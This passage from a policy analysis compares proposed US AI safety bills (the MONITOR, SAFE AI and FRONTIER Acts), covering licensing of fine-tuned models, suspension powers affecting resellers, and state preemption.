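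The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new model matters much more under a licensing rule than under a disclosure rule. If the virology company's version counts as a new advanced model, the company would need federal approval to release it. Otherwise, the company could sell a model with weakened refusals even though the government approved only the original. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes oversight of "the most advanced" AI development. That phrase fits the original developer easily, but it doesn't settle whether the bill would cover a version that someone else has changed.

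The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also aim it at frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency from "frontier labs", with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It describes no duties for resellers or for businesses that deploy a rented model.

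These bills would also affect companies that have no duties under them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model. Every wrapper and reseller that relied on the model would lose it at the same time, much as Synapse's customers lost their cards when the banks froze their accounts. A start-up could prepare by keeping a second supplier, but the Act's reporting duties would not require it to.

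The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call this a remarkable political shift. States could therefore still write their own rules for fine-tuners and resellers, and California's laws on companion chatbots would still apply to the companies that offer these chatbots.
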